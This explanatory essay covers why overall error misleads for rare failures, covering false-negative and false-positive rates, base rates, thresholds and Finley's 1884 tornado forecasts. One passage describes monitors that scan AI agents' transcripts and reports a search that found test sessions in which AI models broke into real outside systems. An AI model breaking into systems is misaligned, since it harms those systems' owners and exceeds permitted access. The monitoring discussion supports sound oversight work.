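# Predicting rare failures: why overall error misleads and what bounds on false-negative and false-positive rates guarantee

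## Failure predictors and the four ways a prediction can turn out

A failure predictor is a rule that monitors a system during a task and warns when it predicts that the attempt will fail. The system may be a robot, a vehicle or an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task over many steps with software tools. The predictor doesn't fix the problem itself, so it is useful only if its warning leads to a response, such as stopping the robot or having a person take a closer look.

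A failure predictor's overall error rate is the fraction of attempts it predicts wrongly. When failures are rare, this rate depends mostly on the attempts that succeed, so a predictor can have a low error rate while missing most failures. When failures are common, a predictor can have a low error rate even if it raises an alarm on nearly every success. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring two rates separately and proving an upper bound on each: the fraction of failures that the predictor misses, and the fraction of successes on which it raises an alarm.

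*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) presents a failure predictor for a small drone that has to fly past obstacles. One neural network chooses the drone's path from a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. A second network, the failure predictor, processes the newest depth images twenty times a second. If it outputs "failure", an emergency routine stops and lands the drone. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning has to come at least ten images before the crash.

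AI companies run a comparable check on the agents that do their internal work. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, separate AI models called monitors read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, which human reviewers then judge. Serious incidents can be very rare among the transcripts scanned. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a search for test sessions in which its models had broken into real outside systems. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million to a second scan. The scans found four incidents, spanning seven runs, that the company already knew about, and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four because it left out the transcripts containing the fourth.

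These monitors analyze a session after it has ended, so they "predict" only in the sense that they produce a verdict before a person does. Other monitors warn while the agent is still working, including those in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The same four outcomes apply to all of them.

### The run as the unit

A run is one complete trial of the monitored system, such as one flight, or one agent session from the first instruction to the last action. In robotics papers, a run is usually called a "rollout" or "episode", and in papers on agents it is called a "trajectory". Each run has one label, failure or success, under a criterion that must be set beforehand. For the drone, failure means a collision. For a robot arm in the same paper, it means not lifting a mug off the table, or pressing on it with more than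 20 newtons.

Whether a warning is correct can depend on how failure is defined. Huang and colleagues examined 265 customer-service runs that a benchmark had marked as successes and found that 21 broke explicit rules about how the agent should use its tools. A warning on one of those 21 runs is a false alarm under the benchmark's label, but a catch if breaking those rules counts as failure.

A run has one label, but the predictor produces an output at every step, ŷₜ = 1 if it warns at step t and ŷₜ = 0 if it does not. Farid and colleagues define the prediction for the run as the largest ŷₜ over all steps before T_fail, where T_fail is the step at which the failure happens or, in a successful run, one step past the end. A single warning before T_fail therefore counts as a catch if the run fails and as a false alarm if it succeeds.

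Farid and colleagues treat each run as a single data point. This matches how a warning works in practice, because once the drone has halted, the predictor's output on later images no longer matters. The proofs of the error bounds also rely on the data points being independent. Flights through independently drawn environments meet this condition, but consecutive images from one flight look much alike, so a thousand of them are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

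Agent logs also tend to label only the run as a whole, with a final verdict and nothing about individual steps. Baidya and colleagues asked three language models to rate every turn of failed dialogues and agent sessions for its relevance to the failure. Across five datasets, the models rated only about 5 to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came on average between 59 and 84% of the way through. There may be little to detect for most of a failed run, so it would be odd to count an error for each step the predictor doesn't flag.

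When errors are counted by run, a long run offers many chances for a false alarm. Suppose a successful flight lasts 25 seconds, or 500 images, and the predictor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly warning on each image, independently. It then raises a false alarm in about 39% of such flights. Designers therefore often require more than one high reading. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only when its score stays above a threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames. In that paper, each frame also has its own label, which is positive from the onset of a failure onwards. Error rates over frames should not be compared with error rates over runs, because they measure different things.

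Counting by run also ignores how late a warning comes. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) counts a warning at any step of a failed run as a catch, but reports the time of the first warning separately. This separate measure is needed because a method can catch most failures too late to be of much use. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, two older methods caught most of the failed runs on three of four benchmarks, but their alerts arrived just before the run ended, when little could still be saved.

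When a warning stops a run, we can't see how the run would have ended. To find out whether the drone would have crashed, Farid and colleagues flew the stopped trials again without the predictor.

### The four outcomes

Failure is the positive class, so a positive prediction means "this run will fail", just as a positive medical test indicates disease. A negative prediction means "this run will succeed". Papers code these outcomes differently. Farid and colleagues write 1 for a failed run, while Huang and colleagues write 1 for a successful one, so it helps to check the coding before copying a formula.

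Each run has two possible predictions and two possible endings, so a prediction can turn out in four ways. The table sorts 1,000 invented runs, 20 of which fail, into these four groups.

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 15 (true positives, or catches) | 49 (false positives, or false alarms) | 64 |
| **No warning** | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 931 (true negatives) | 936 |
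| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from these counts.

| Quantity | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | Share of all runs that fail | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Overall error | Share of all runs with a wrong prediction | (5 + 49) / 1,000 | 5.4% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Among runs that fail, the share without a warning | 5 / 20 | 25% |
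| False-positive rate (FPR) | Among runs that succeed, the share with a warning | 49 / 980 | 5% |
| Precision | Among runs with a warning, the share that really fail | 15 / 64 | 23% |

The base rate is also called the prevalence, and overall error is one minus accuracy. The share of failures that the predictor catches, here 75%, is called recall or the true-positive rate, and it equals one minus the FNR.

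Precision is low because there are 49 times as many successes as failures, so flagging one success in twenty produces more false alarms than catching three failures in four produces correct warnings. Real detectors produce similar tables. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, tested a detector on a robot-control model in simulated tabletop tasks, where 58 of 1,936 runs failed. It caught 85% of the failures at an FPR of about 10%. Those rates imply roughly 49 catches, 9 misses and 180 false alarms, so only about one warning in five came from a failing run.

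### Shares of all runs and shares of failures

The five misses in the table are 0.5% of all runs and 25% of the failures. The 0.5% is the joint probability that a run fails and the predictor gives no warning. The 25% is the conditional probability that the predictor gives no warning, given that the run fails. The FNR is always this conditional probability. Farid and colleagues write the joint probability as p(0∩1) and the conditional probability as p(0|1), with the prediction first and the true outcome second.

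The base rate connects the two:

p(0∩1) = FNR × π = 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005

The same step for false alarms, with the share of successes in place of the share of failures, gives the overall error as a weighted sum:

overall error = FNR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = 0.005 + 0.049 = 0.054

The joint probability that a run fails and the predictor misses it can be low simply because failures are rare. With a base rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of runs fail, missed failures cannot exceed 2% of runs, however bad the predictor is. An operator who reads that 0.5% of runs are missed failures knows roughly how often failures will go unpredicted, but cannot tell from that figure alone whether the predictor caught most of them. That requires dividing by the base rate. When failures are rare, the base rate is small and uncertain, and Farid and colleagues point out that dividing by it gives only a loose estimate. They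 bound the conditional rates directly instead.

The probability of a warning given a failure is also different from the probability of a failure given a warning. In the table, the first is 75% and the second, called precision, is 23%. The first matters to a designer who wants to know what the predictor can detect, and the second to a reviewer who has to open the flagged sessions. FNR and FPR are class-conditional rates, since FNR is calculated only from failures and FPR only from successes. Adding more successful runs of the same kind leaves both rates unchanged but lowers precision.

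### Scores and thresholds

Most predictors compute a numerical score at each step and warn when it reaches a threshold. Because one warning is enough, a run triggers a warning exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold (in a failed run, the highest score before the failure). A run of any length can therefore be summarized by that one number. Rao and colleagues use this to set their threshold. Their score measures how unsettled the robot's controller is as it computes each batch of movements. They keep a running sum of the excess over a normal level, and set the threshold by looking at the peak of that sum in 50 successful runs.

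A threshold can separate failing runs from successful ones without error only if every failing run scores higher than every successful one. In practice the scores overlap, as in the case studies of Rao and colleagues. In one failed run, the robot turned on the wrong stove burner without hesitating, and its score stayed low. In some successful runs, the robot fumbled, tried again and recovered, and its score rose high enough to raise an alarm. Because the failed run scored lower than these successful ones, no threshold can classify them all correctly.

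Moving the threshold therefore lowers one error rate but raises the other, and lowering both takes a better score. Suppose that in the invented example a higher threshold cuts the false alarms from 49 to 10 but also cuts the failures caught from 15 to 8. The FPR drops from 5% to about 1%, and the FNR rises from 25% to 60%. A lower threshold might catch 18 of the 20 failures but produce 196 false alarms, for an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 20%.

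The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of failures caught against the FPR at every possible threshold. A score with no information about failure gives a diagonal line, and a better score bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the predictor flags every failure and no successes. Each axis is a rate within one class, failures or successes, so changing only the base rate does not move the curve.

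Designers can make a similar trade by changing the rule that combines several scores. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), computes one score from what the robot observes and another from the actions it generates, and warns only when both exceed their thresholds. It still predicted 91% of failures in tests. A variant that warns when either score is high raised many more false alarms, but it suits cases where the priority is to catch as many failures as possible, and early, such as when a failure could injure someone. Baidya and colleagues describe the opposite preference in a busy customer-support service, which may care most about avoiding costly false alarms.

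## What a low overall error does and does not show

The predictor in the table of 1,000 invented runs catches three failures in four and has an overall error of 5.4%. A predictor that never warned would have a lower overall error, 2%, because it would be wrong only on the 20 runs that fail. The detector that Rao and colleagues tested on simulated tabletop tasks also has a higher overall error than one that never raises an alarm. Its reported rates imply about 189 wrong predictions in 1,936 runs, or 9.8%, compared with 3%.

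### How the base rate weights the two errors

Missed failures and false alarms, each as a share of all runs, add up to the overall error:

overall error = π × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR

Overall error is therefore an average of the two rates, weighted by how common failures and successes are, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. At a base rate of 2%, cutting the FPR by one percentage point lowers the overall error by 0.98 points, as much as cutting the FNR by 49 points. A designer who tunes a predictor purely for overall error would accept missing 48 more of every 100 failures to avoid a false alarm on one more of every 100 successes.

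A predictor that never warns has an FNR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its overall error is π. One that always warns has an overall error of 1 − π. Anyone who knows which outcome is more common can therefore achieve the smaller of π and 1 − π without looking at any observations. An overall error of 2% is impressive if half of all runs fail, but if only 1% fail, never warning does better, with an error of 1%.

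When failures are the rarer outcome, a predictor beats this baseline only if more than half of its warnings are correct. The baseline never warns, so relative to it, each warning on a failing run removes an error and each warning on a successful run adds one. The invented predictor gives 15 correct warnings and 49 false alarms, so it makes 34 more errors than the baseline.

### What a bound on overall error implies

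Suppose that a proof or a very large test establishes that the overall error is at most e. Neither term in the sum can be negative, so each term on its own is at most e. Dividing by the weights gives

FNR ≤ e / π and FPR ≤ e / (1 − π)

The table applies these formulas to an overall error of at most 2%.

| Base rate π | Limit on FNR | Limit on FPR | Error of the best constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
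| 50% | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 1% | none (the formula gives 200%) | 2.0% | 1% |

When the base rate of failures is 50%, a 2% bound on overall error is nearly as good as separate bounds on the false-negative and false-positive rates. At a base rate of 10%, the same bound allows one failure in five to go without a warning. At 1%, it doesn't limit misses, because missing every failure would add only 1 percentage point to the overall error.

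These limits can't be tightened, because some predictors reach them exactly. At a base rate of 10%, a predictor that raises no false alarms and misses 20% of failures has an overall error of exactly 2%. At a base rate of 1%, 100 of every 10,000 runs fail. A predictor that misses all 100 failures and raises false alarms on 100 successes makes 200 errors, or 2% of the runs, so it satisfies the bound even though every warning it gives is wrong.

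A small enough overall error e would still guarantee a low FNR. At a base rate of 1%, guaranteeing an FNR of at most 10% requires an overall error of at most 0.1%. But this also limits the FPR to about 0.1%, which may be far stricter than the operator needs. A predictor with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 1% would suit many purposes, but its overall error is about 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit.

Farid and colleagues prove a bound on overall error, then write that such a bound can be insufficient in practice. They add that a predictor can perform badly even with infinite data. More data makes the estimate of overall error more accurate, but the designer is still minimizing an average weighted toward the more common outcome, and the predictor with the lowest average can be very poor on the rarer one.

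Success can also be the rarer outcome. Suppose a robot attempts a task that is still too hard for it, and 950 of 1,000 runs fail. A predictor that warns on all 950 failures and on 45 of the 50 successes has an overall error of 4.5%, slightly better than the 5% from always warning. Its precision of about 95% doesn't reveal a problem either, but its FPR is 90%. If each warning stops the robot, only 5 of the 50 runs that would have succeeded can finish. The formula for the FPR gives a limit of 100% when e = 5% and the base rate is 95%.

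### Finley's tornado forecasts

Forecasters met this problem in the nineteenth century. In July 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs. From March to May, Finley used the morning and afternoon weather maps to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes over the next 8 or sometimes 16 hours. He scored "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. One district in one forecast period corresponds to a run, and a tornado to a failure.

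| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of his tornado forecasts that were correct. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, lists his claimed accuracy as 95.6% to 98.6%, depending on the time and district. Of all 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

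Critics responded within weeks. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes a letter to *Science* signed only "G", which said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same point with Finley's data. Forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Beh suspects that Gilbert was also "G", but this is unconfirmed.

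Finley's FNR was 45% (23/51), and his FPR was 2.6% (72/2,752). Because the base rate was only 1.8% (51/2,803), missing nearly half of the tornadoes added just 0.8 percentage points to his overall error of 3.4% and barely affected the figure he published. False alarms contributed the other 2.6 points.

Gilbert wrote that constant "no tornado" forecasts would have beaten Finley's in every period (reproduced in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). The counts in Murphy's paper support this for three of the four periods.

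| Period | Tornado forecasts | Correct tornado forecasts | Tornadoes | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of "no tornado" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 | 13 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 10 | 8 | 14 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 22 | 3 | 10 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

The exception is the set of 8-hour forecasts for May, the only set in which more than half of Finley's tornado forecasts were correct. It has the highest accuracy of the four sets, but Finley missed 6 of its 14 tornadoes. In April he missed only 3 of 14, but his accuracy was lower because he raised more false alarms. With so few tornadoes, the difference in misses could be luck, but the May forecasts would have had the higher accuracy even if the difference were not luck.

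Finley's forecasts did carry information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. He warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts fully, so some of the 72 apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### The measures that Gilbert and Peirce proposed

Gilbert wanted a measure that would not reward a forecaster for the thousands of easy "no tornado" forecasts. His "ratio of verification" leaves them out and divides the correct tornado forecasts by all cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both:

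28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, to come true by luck. He then subtracted that number from the top and bottom of the fraction to get his "ratio of success", which is 0.216 for Finley. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero on both measures.

Gilbert himself objected to the first ratio because equal skill would earn different scores for common and rare events. Even with his correction for luck, the score still depends on how common the event is. If tornadoes had occurred in half of all cases and Finley's FNR and FPR had stayed the same, the corrected ratio would have risen from 0.216 to about 0.35.

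In November 1884 the logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a different solution in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined an infallible witness answering a fraction i of the questions and an ignorant one answering the rest, saying "tornado" a fraction j of the time regardless of the weather. When a tornado occurs, the chance that the pair forecast it is i + (1 − i)j. When none occurs, the chance that they forecast one is (1 − i)j, since only the ignorant witness makes that mistake. Subtracting the second from the first leaves i, which Peirce took as the measure of success.

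The first chance is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster catches, or 1 − FNR, and the second is the FPR. Peirce's index is therefore

i = 1 − FNR − FPR

For Finley's forecasts, the index is 1 − 0.451 − 0.026 = 0.523. His results match what would happen if a perfect forecaster handled 52% of the cases and a guesser handled the rest, predicting "tornado" for about 5% of them. Beh notes that the index is identical to Youden's J, which Youden published in 1950 for medical tests.

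Peirce's index doesn't include the base rate, so it stays the same when tornadoes become more or less common, as long as the FNR and FPR don't change. Never warning and always warning both score zero. The index also reverses the order of Finley's two best periods, with 0.77 for April and 0.57 for the 8-hour forecasts in May.

But Peirce's index is still a single number that weights FNR and FPR equally. If Finley's two rates had been swapped, he would have missed only one or two of the 51 tornadoes and raised about 1,240 false alarms instead of 72. His score would still have been 0.523, although the difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to act on the forecasts.

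The mathematician Myrick Doolittle objected more broadly. According to Murphy, Doolittle adjusted Finley's accuracy for chance in 1888 and obtained 0.355, but denied that the result had any scientific value. He thought Finley was wrong to average the success rates of two different kinds of prediction, and that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent". His objection is close to the modern proposal to report the FNR and the FPR separately.

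### Beating the base rate

In the letter, "G" asked that experts get credit only for how much better they do than someone ignorant of the subject could. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), the clinical psychologists Meehl and Rosen similarly argued that a psychological test must lead to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. If 90% of a clinic's patients don't have a condition, a test for it has to be right more than 90% of the time. Meehl and Rosen added that they could rarely check this, because published studies of such tests almost never reported base rates.

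A failure predictor must have an overall error below the smaller of π and 1 − π to beat the baseline. This requirement is a good check on an impressive accuracy figure, but meeting it proves little about how well the predictor handles the rarer outcome. At a base rate of 10%, a predictor that misses four failures in five but never raises a false alarm has an overall error of 8%, which beats the baseline of 10%. A predictor that doesn't meet the requirement can still be useful. The detector that Rao and colleagues tested caught 85% of failures, which may well justify reviewing five flagged runs to find one that fails.

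According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed colleagues confusing two probabilities. They treated the chance that a patient with a diagnosis shows a certain sign as the chance that a patient with the sign has the diagnosis. The first corresponds to the share of failures caught and the second to precision, and the distinction is still easy to get wrong. The CAWCR page gives an odds ratio of about 45 for Finley's forecasts and describes it as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. Those odds were actually 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast divided by the odds after a forecast of no tornado.

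### The argument against overall error and a defence of it

The argument against relying on overall error has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Overall error weights the FNR by the share of runs that fail and the FPR by the share that succeed.
2. If one outcome is rare enough, a predictor can therefore be wrong about nearly every case of it and still have a low overall error.
3. In many places where people want failure predictors, one outcome is that rare.
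4. A predictor that misses most failures, or warns on most successes, does not do its job.
5. So a low overall error does not show that a predictor does its job.

The first two premises are arithmetic. The third depends on the setting. It clearly holds for Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins, which found incidents spanning seven runs. If each run was one transcript and the search missed none, a monitor that flagged nothing would have been wrong on about 1.5 of every 100 million transcripts. The premise does not hold for a benchmark on which an agent fails half the time, where a low overall error does limit both the false-negative and false-positive rates.

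Defenders of overall error can dispute the fourth premise. Suppose that a miss and a false alarm each cause the same harm, c, and that correct predictions cause none. The average harm per run is then c times the overall error, so the predictor with the lowest overall error causes the least harm. If that predictor never warns, then never warning is the right policy, and an FNR of 100% is not a defect. Under these assumptions, Gilbert's comparison shows that the public would have been better off without Finley's forecasts, because Finley made 95 errors and never warning would have produced 51.

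The reasoning is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad. A drone that lands unnecessarily loses a little time, while one that crashes may be destroyed. In Finley's case, issuing the forecasts is better than never forecasting a tornado if a missed tornado does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm (72 false alarms divided by 28 correctly forecast tornadoes).

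The defence also needs the base rate of failures to be the same in testing and in use. Developers often test on a set with a much higher failure rate than they expect in use, so that they have enough failures to learn from. Suppose half the runs in a test set fail. Predictor A has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, and predictor B has an FNR of 2% and an FPR of 10%, so both have an overall error of 6%. If only 1% of runs fail in use, A's overall error falls to 2.1% and B's rises to 9.9%, a difference that the overall error on the test set doesn't show. Although both predictors had a low overall error in testing, both now have a higher one than a predictor that never predicts failure, which would be wrong on only 1% of runs.

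If the developers had reported the FNR and FPR separately, an operator could have worked out these figures in advance for any base rate, as long as the two rates stayed the same. The operator could also have weighted the two kinds of error realistically. The overall error of 6% is not enough for either calculation, because it is compatible with an FNR anywhere from 0 to 12%.

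## How the best threshold moves with the base rate

Overall error weights the miss and false-alarm rates according to the base rate, so the threshold that minimizes it changes with the base rate. As failures get rarer, this threshold rises, and a predictor using it misses a larger share of them.

### The one-half rule

Let x be the evidence available about a run, such as its highest score, and let η(x) be the probability that a run with this evidence fails. Warning is a mistake with probability 1 − η(x), and not warning is a mistake with probability η(x). Warning therefore has the smaller chance of error when

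η(x) > 1/2

The overall error is the average chance of error across all runs, so a predictor that makes the better choice for every value of x has the lowest overall error of any predictor using the same evidence. Statisticians call this predictor the Bayes classifier.

Standard learning algorithms are designed for high accuracy, so they implicitly use a cut-off of 1/2, as Elkan notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). When all classes but one are rare, the decision-tree program C4.5 often prunes its tree until it puts every case in the common class, in which case a failure predictor built this way would never give a warning.

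The cut-off of 1/2 applies at every base rate, but η(x) itself depends on the base rate. Let f₁(x) be the probability (or, for a continuous score, the probability density) of evidence x among failing runs, and f₀(x) the same among successful runs. By Bayes' theorem,

η(x) = π f₁(x) / [π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)]

This is more than 1/2 when π f₁(x) is larger than (1 − π) f₀(x). Rearranging gives the same rule in another form:

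f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − π) / π

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the evidence is among failures as among successes. The right side is the number of successes per failure. If half of all runs fail, any evidence that is more common among failures than among successes justifies a warning. At a base rate of 10%, the evidence must be more than 9 times as common among failures, and at 1%, more than 99 times.

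This explains why Finley's forecasts had a higher overall error than always forecasting "no tornado". His tornado forecasts had a likelihood ratio of about 21, but there were 54 cases without a tornado for every case with one. Similarly, the detector that Rao and colleagues tested gave warnings about 8.5 times as often in failing runs as in successful ones, but there were 32 successful runs for every failing one.

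### An example with two score distributions

Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of failing runs follow N(2,1). The two densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − 2)²/2), so the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2). Setting this equal to (1 − π)/π and taking logarithms gives the threshold with the lowest overall error:

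t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

The FPR is the share of N(0,1) above t, or 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The FNR is the share of N(2,1) below t, or Φ(t − 2).

| Base rate π | Best threshold | FNR | FPR | Overall error | Error of the best constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50% |
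| 10% | 2.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 10% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 82.8% | 0.16% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90.3% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 1% |

As the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the overall error drops from 15.9% to 0.95%, but the share of failures the predictor misses rises from 16% to 90%. At a base rate of 90%, the false-negative and false-positive rates are the reverse of those at 10%, and the best predictor raises a false alarm on more than half of the successful runs.

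More data would not improve these results, because the predictor in the table already uses the exact score distributions and the exact base rate.

With a more informative score, the best threshold would miss fewer failures. If failing runs had scores distributed as N(4,1) instead of N(2,1), the best threshold at a base rate of 1% would miss only 20% of failures, with an FPR of 0.08%.

In this example, a high enough score always justifies a warning, because the likelihood ratio keeps growing with the score. With other kinds of evidence, the ratio may have an upper limit. If no observation is more than 20 times as common among failures as among successes, the best predictor never warns when there are more than 20 successes per failure, that is, when the base rate is below about 4.8%. Farid and colleagues construct a case in which the best predictor never warns once 87.5% of runs succeed.

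### Keeping the threshold fixed

If the designer instead leaves the threshold at 1, the FNR and FPR stay at 15.9% at every base rate, because each depends only on how scores are distributed within one class. The table compares three choices for 10,000 runs at a base rate of 1%, so 100 of them fail.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
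| Never warn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3.30 (lowest overall error) | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 1.00 (fixed) | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |

The fixed threshold catches 74 more failures than the threshold with the lowest overall error, but it raises about 21 extra false alarms for each additional failure caught. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 21 times as much harm as a false alarm.

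Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, use the same pair of distributions to show how the threshold with the lowest overall error moves when the class shares change. They wanted to find social media posts about sensitive events such as strikes. Chinese censors delete these posts at an unknown rate, which changes the share of relevant posts in the data and therefore that threshold.

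In their example, the protected class has scores distributed as N(0,1), so the error they want to limit corresponds to the FPR here. When the two classes are equally common, the best threshold is 1 and this error is 15.9%. When the other class becomes twice as common, the threshold falls to 0.65 and the error rises to 25.7%. A rule that caps the error at 5% has a threshold of 1.65 and misclassifies about 36% of the other class in both situations. The threshold stays the same because it depends only on the protected class's scores.

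Xia and colleagues found a similar problem in real posts. Of 4,579 labelled posts from Guangdong province, 774 were about strikes. Five standard methods that minimise overall error missed between 67% and 100% of the strike posts. The same kinds of methods missed between 15% and 20% when the researchers capped the share of strike posts missed at 20%. The posts evidently contained enough information to identify most of those about strikes, and the standard methods did poorly largely because of where they put the threshold.

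### Using a model at a different base rate

The base rate of failure in use often differs from the rate in a predictor's training or test data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for detectors of failed agent runs, but 144 of the 165 runs in the test failed. The paper notes that no real deployment has such a high failure rate. At the paper's main threshold, the FPR is 10%. If only 1% of runs failed, a detector with that FPR would have a precision of about 9%, even if it caught every failure.

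Base rates also vary from place to place. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out that a threshold calibrated at one hospital therefore mislabels risk at another.

If the base rate is the only thing that changes, there is a simple correction. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. Bayes' theorem says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. To move from a training base rate π₀ to a new base rate π, we therefore only need to replace the old starting odds with the new ones:

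new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives an equivalent formula for any number of classes, and Elkan proves the two-class version.

For example, suppose a model trained on equal numbers of failures and successes gives a run a 90% chance of failing, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of runs fail in use, the correction divides the odds by 99, giving odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. If 10% of runs fail, the corrected probability is 50%.

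The operator can get the same warnings by leaving the model's outputs unchanged and moving the cut-off. For a model trained at a base rate of 50%, the cut-off with the lowest overall error is 1 − π, which is 0.9 at a base rate of 10% and 0.99 at 1%. In the two-distribution example, an output of 0.99 corresponds to a score of 3.30, the best threshold for a base rate of 1%.

The opposite case is a model trained where failures are rare and used where they make up half of all runs. The right cut-off is then the training base rate π₀. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested this with TabPFN-2.5, a neural network that classifies table rows by comparing them with a set of labelled examples. In one test with 25 examples, 10% of them from the rarer class, the network missed about 80% of that class at a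 cut-off of 0.5. Across 11 datasets with test data split equally between the classes, setting the cut-off to the rarer class's share of the examples raised average accuracy on the worse-classified class from 45% to 73%. With so few examples of the rarer class, the network also ranked cases less well.

### How well the correction works

Developers often change the base rate themselves by balancing the training data, which raises the share of the rarer class. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, studied the effects of balancing on ten medical datasets. It generally didn't help the models rank patients by risk, and it distorted the predicted probabilities.

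In one dataset, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease. The researchers duplicated randomly chosen patients with the disease until both groups were the same size. A logistic regression trained on this data ranked patients as well as one trained on the original data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for both. But its predicted log odds were too high by 2.08, which matches the shift the correction formula gives, ln(0.889/0.111).

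The formula matched some more flexible models less well. In an intensive care dataset, 4.6% of the cases were deaths, so the formula predicts a shift of 3.03. The shift was 3.16 when the researchers balanced the data by discarding survivors, but only 0.91 when they duplicated deaths instead, perhaps because the model memorised the repeated cases. Applying the formula after duplicating deaths would have made the predicted risks much too low. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible and adjusting the threshold afterwards.

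Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on neural networks they had trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. In the test data, 20% of cases came from the rarer class. Correcting for the true base rate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on a diabetes dataset and from 68.0% to 79.1% on a liver dataset. Both corrected accuracies were still below the 80% that always predicting the common class would have achieved.

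### When the new base rate is unknown

The correction requires the new base rate, which an operator may not know. One way to estimate it uses the share of runs that get a warning, w. This share consists of catches and false alarms:

w = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (w − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The denominator is Peirce's index. The invented predictor from the table of 1,000 runs has an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 5%, and it warns on 6.4% of runs. The formula gives (0.064 − 0.05)/0.70, or 2%, which is the correct base rate. But when failures are rare, most warnings are false alarms, so a small mistake in the FPR changes the estimate a lot. If the operator believed the FPR was 6%, the estimate would drop to 0.6%.

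Saerens and colleagues propose a method that estimates the base rate from the predicted probabilities instead of just the warnings. It starts from the training base rate and corrects the probability for every new case. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the new estimate, and the method repeats these steps until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data with a true base rate of 10%, its average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the method based on warnings.

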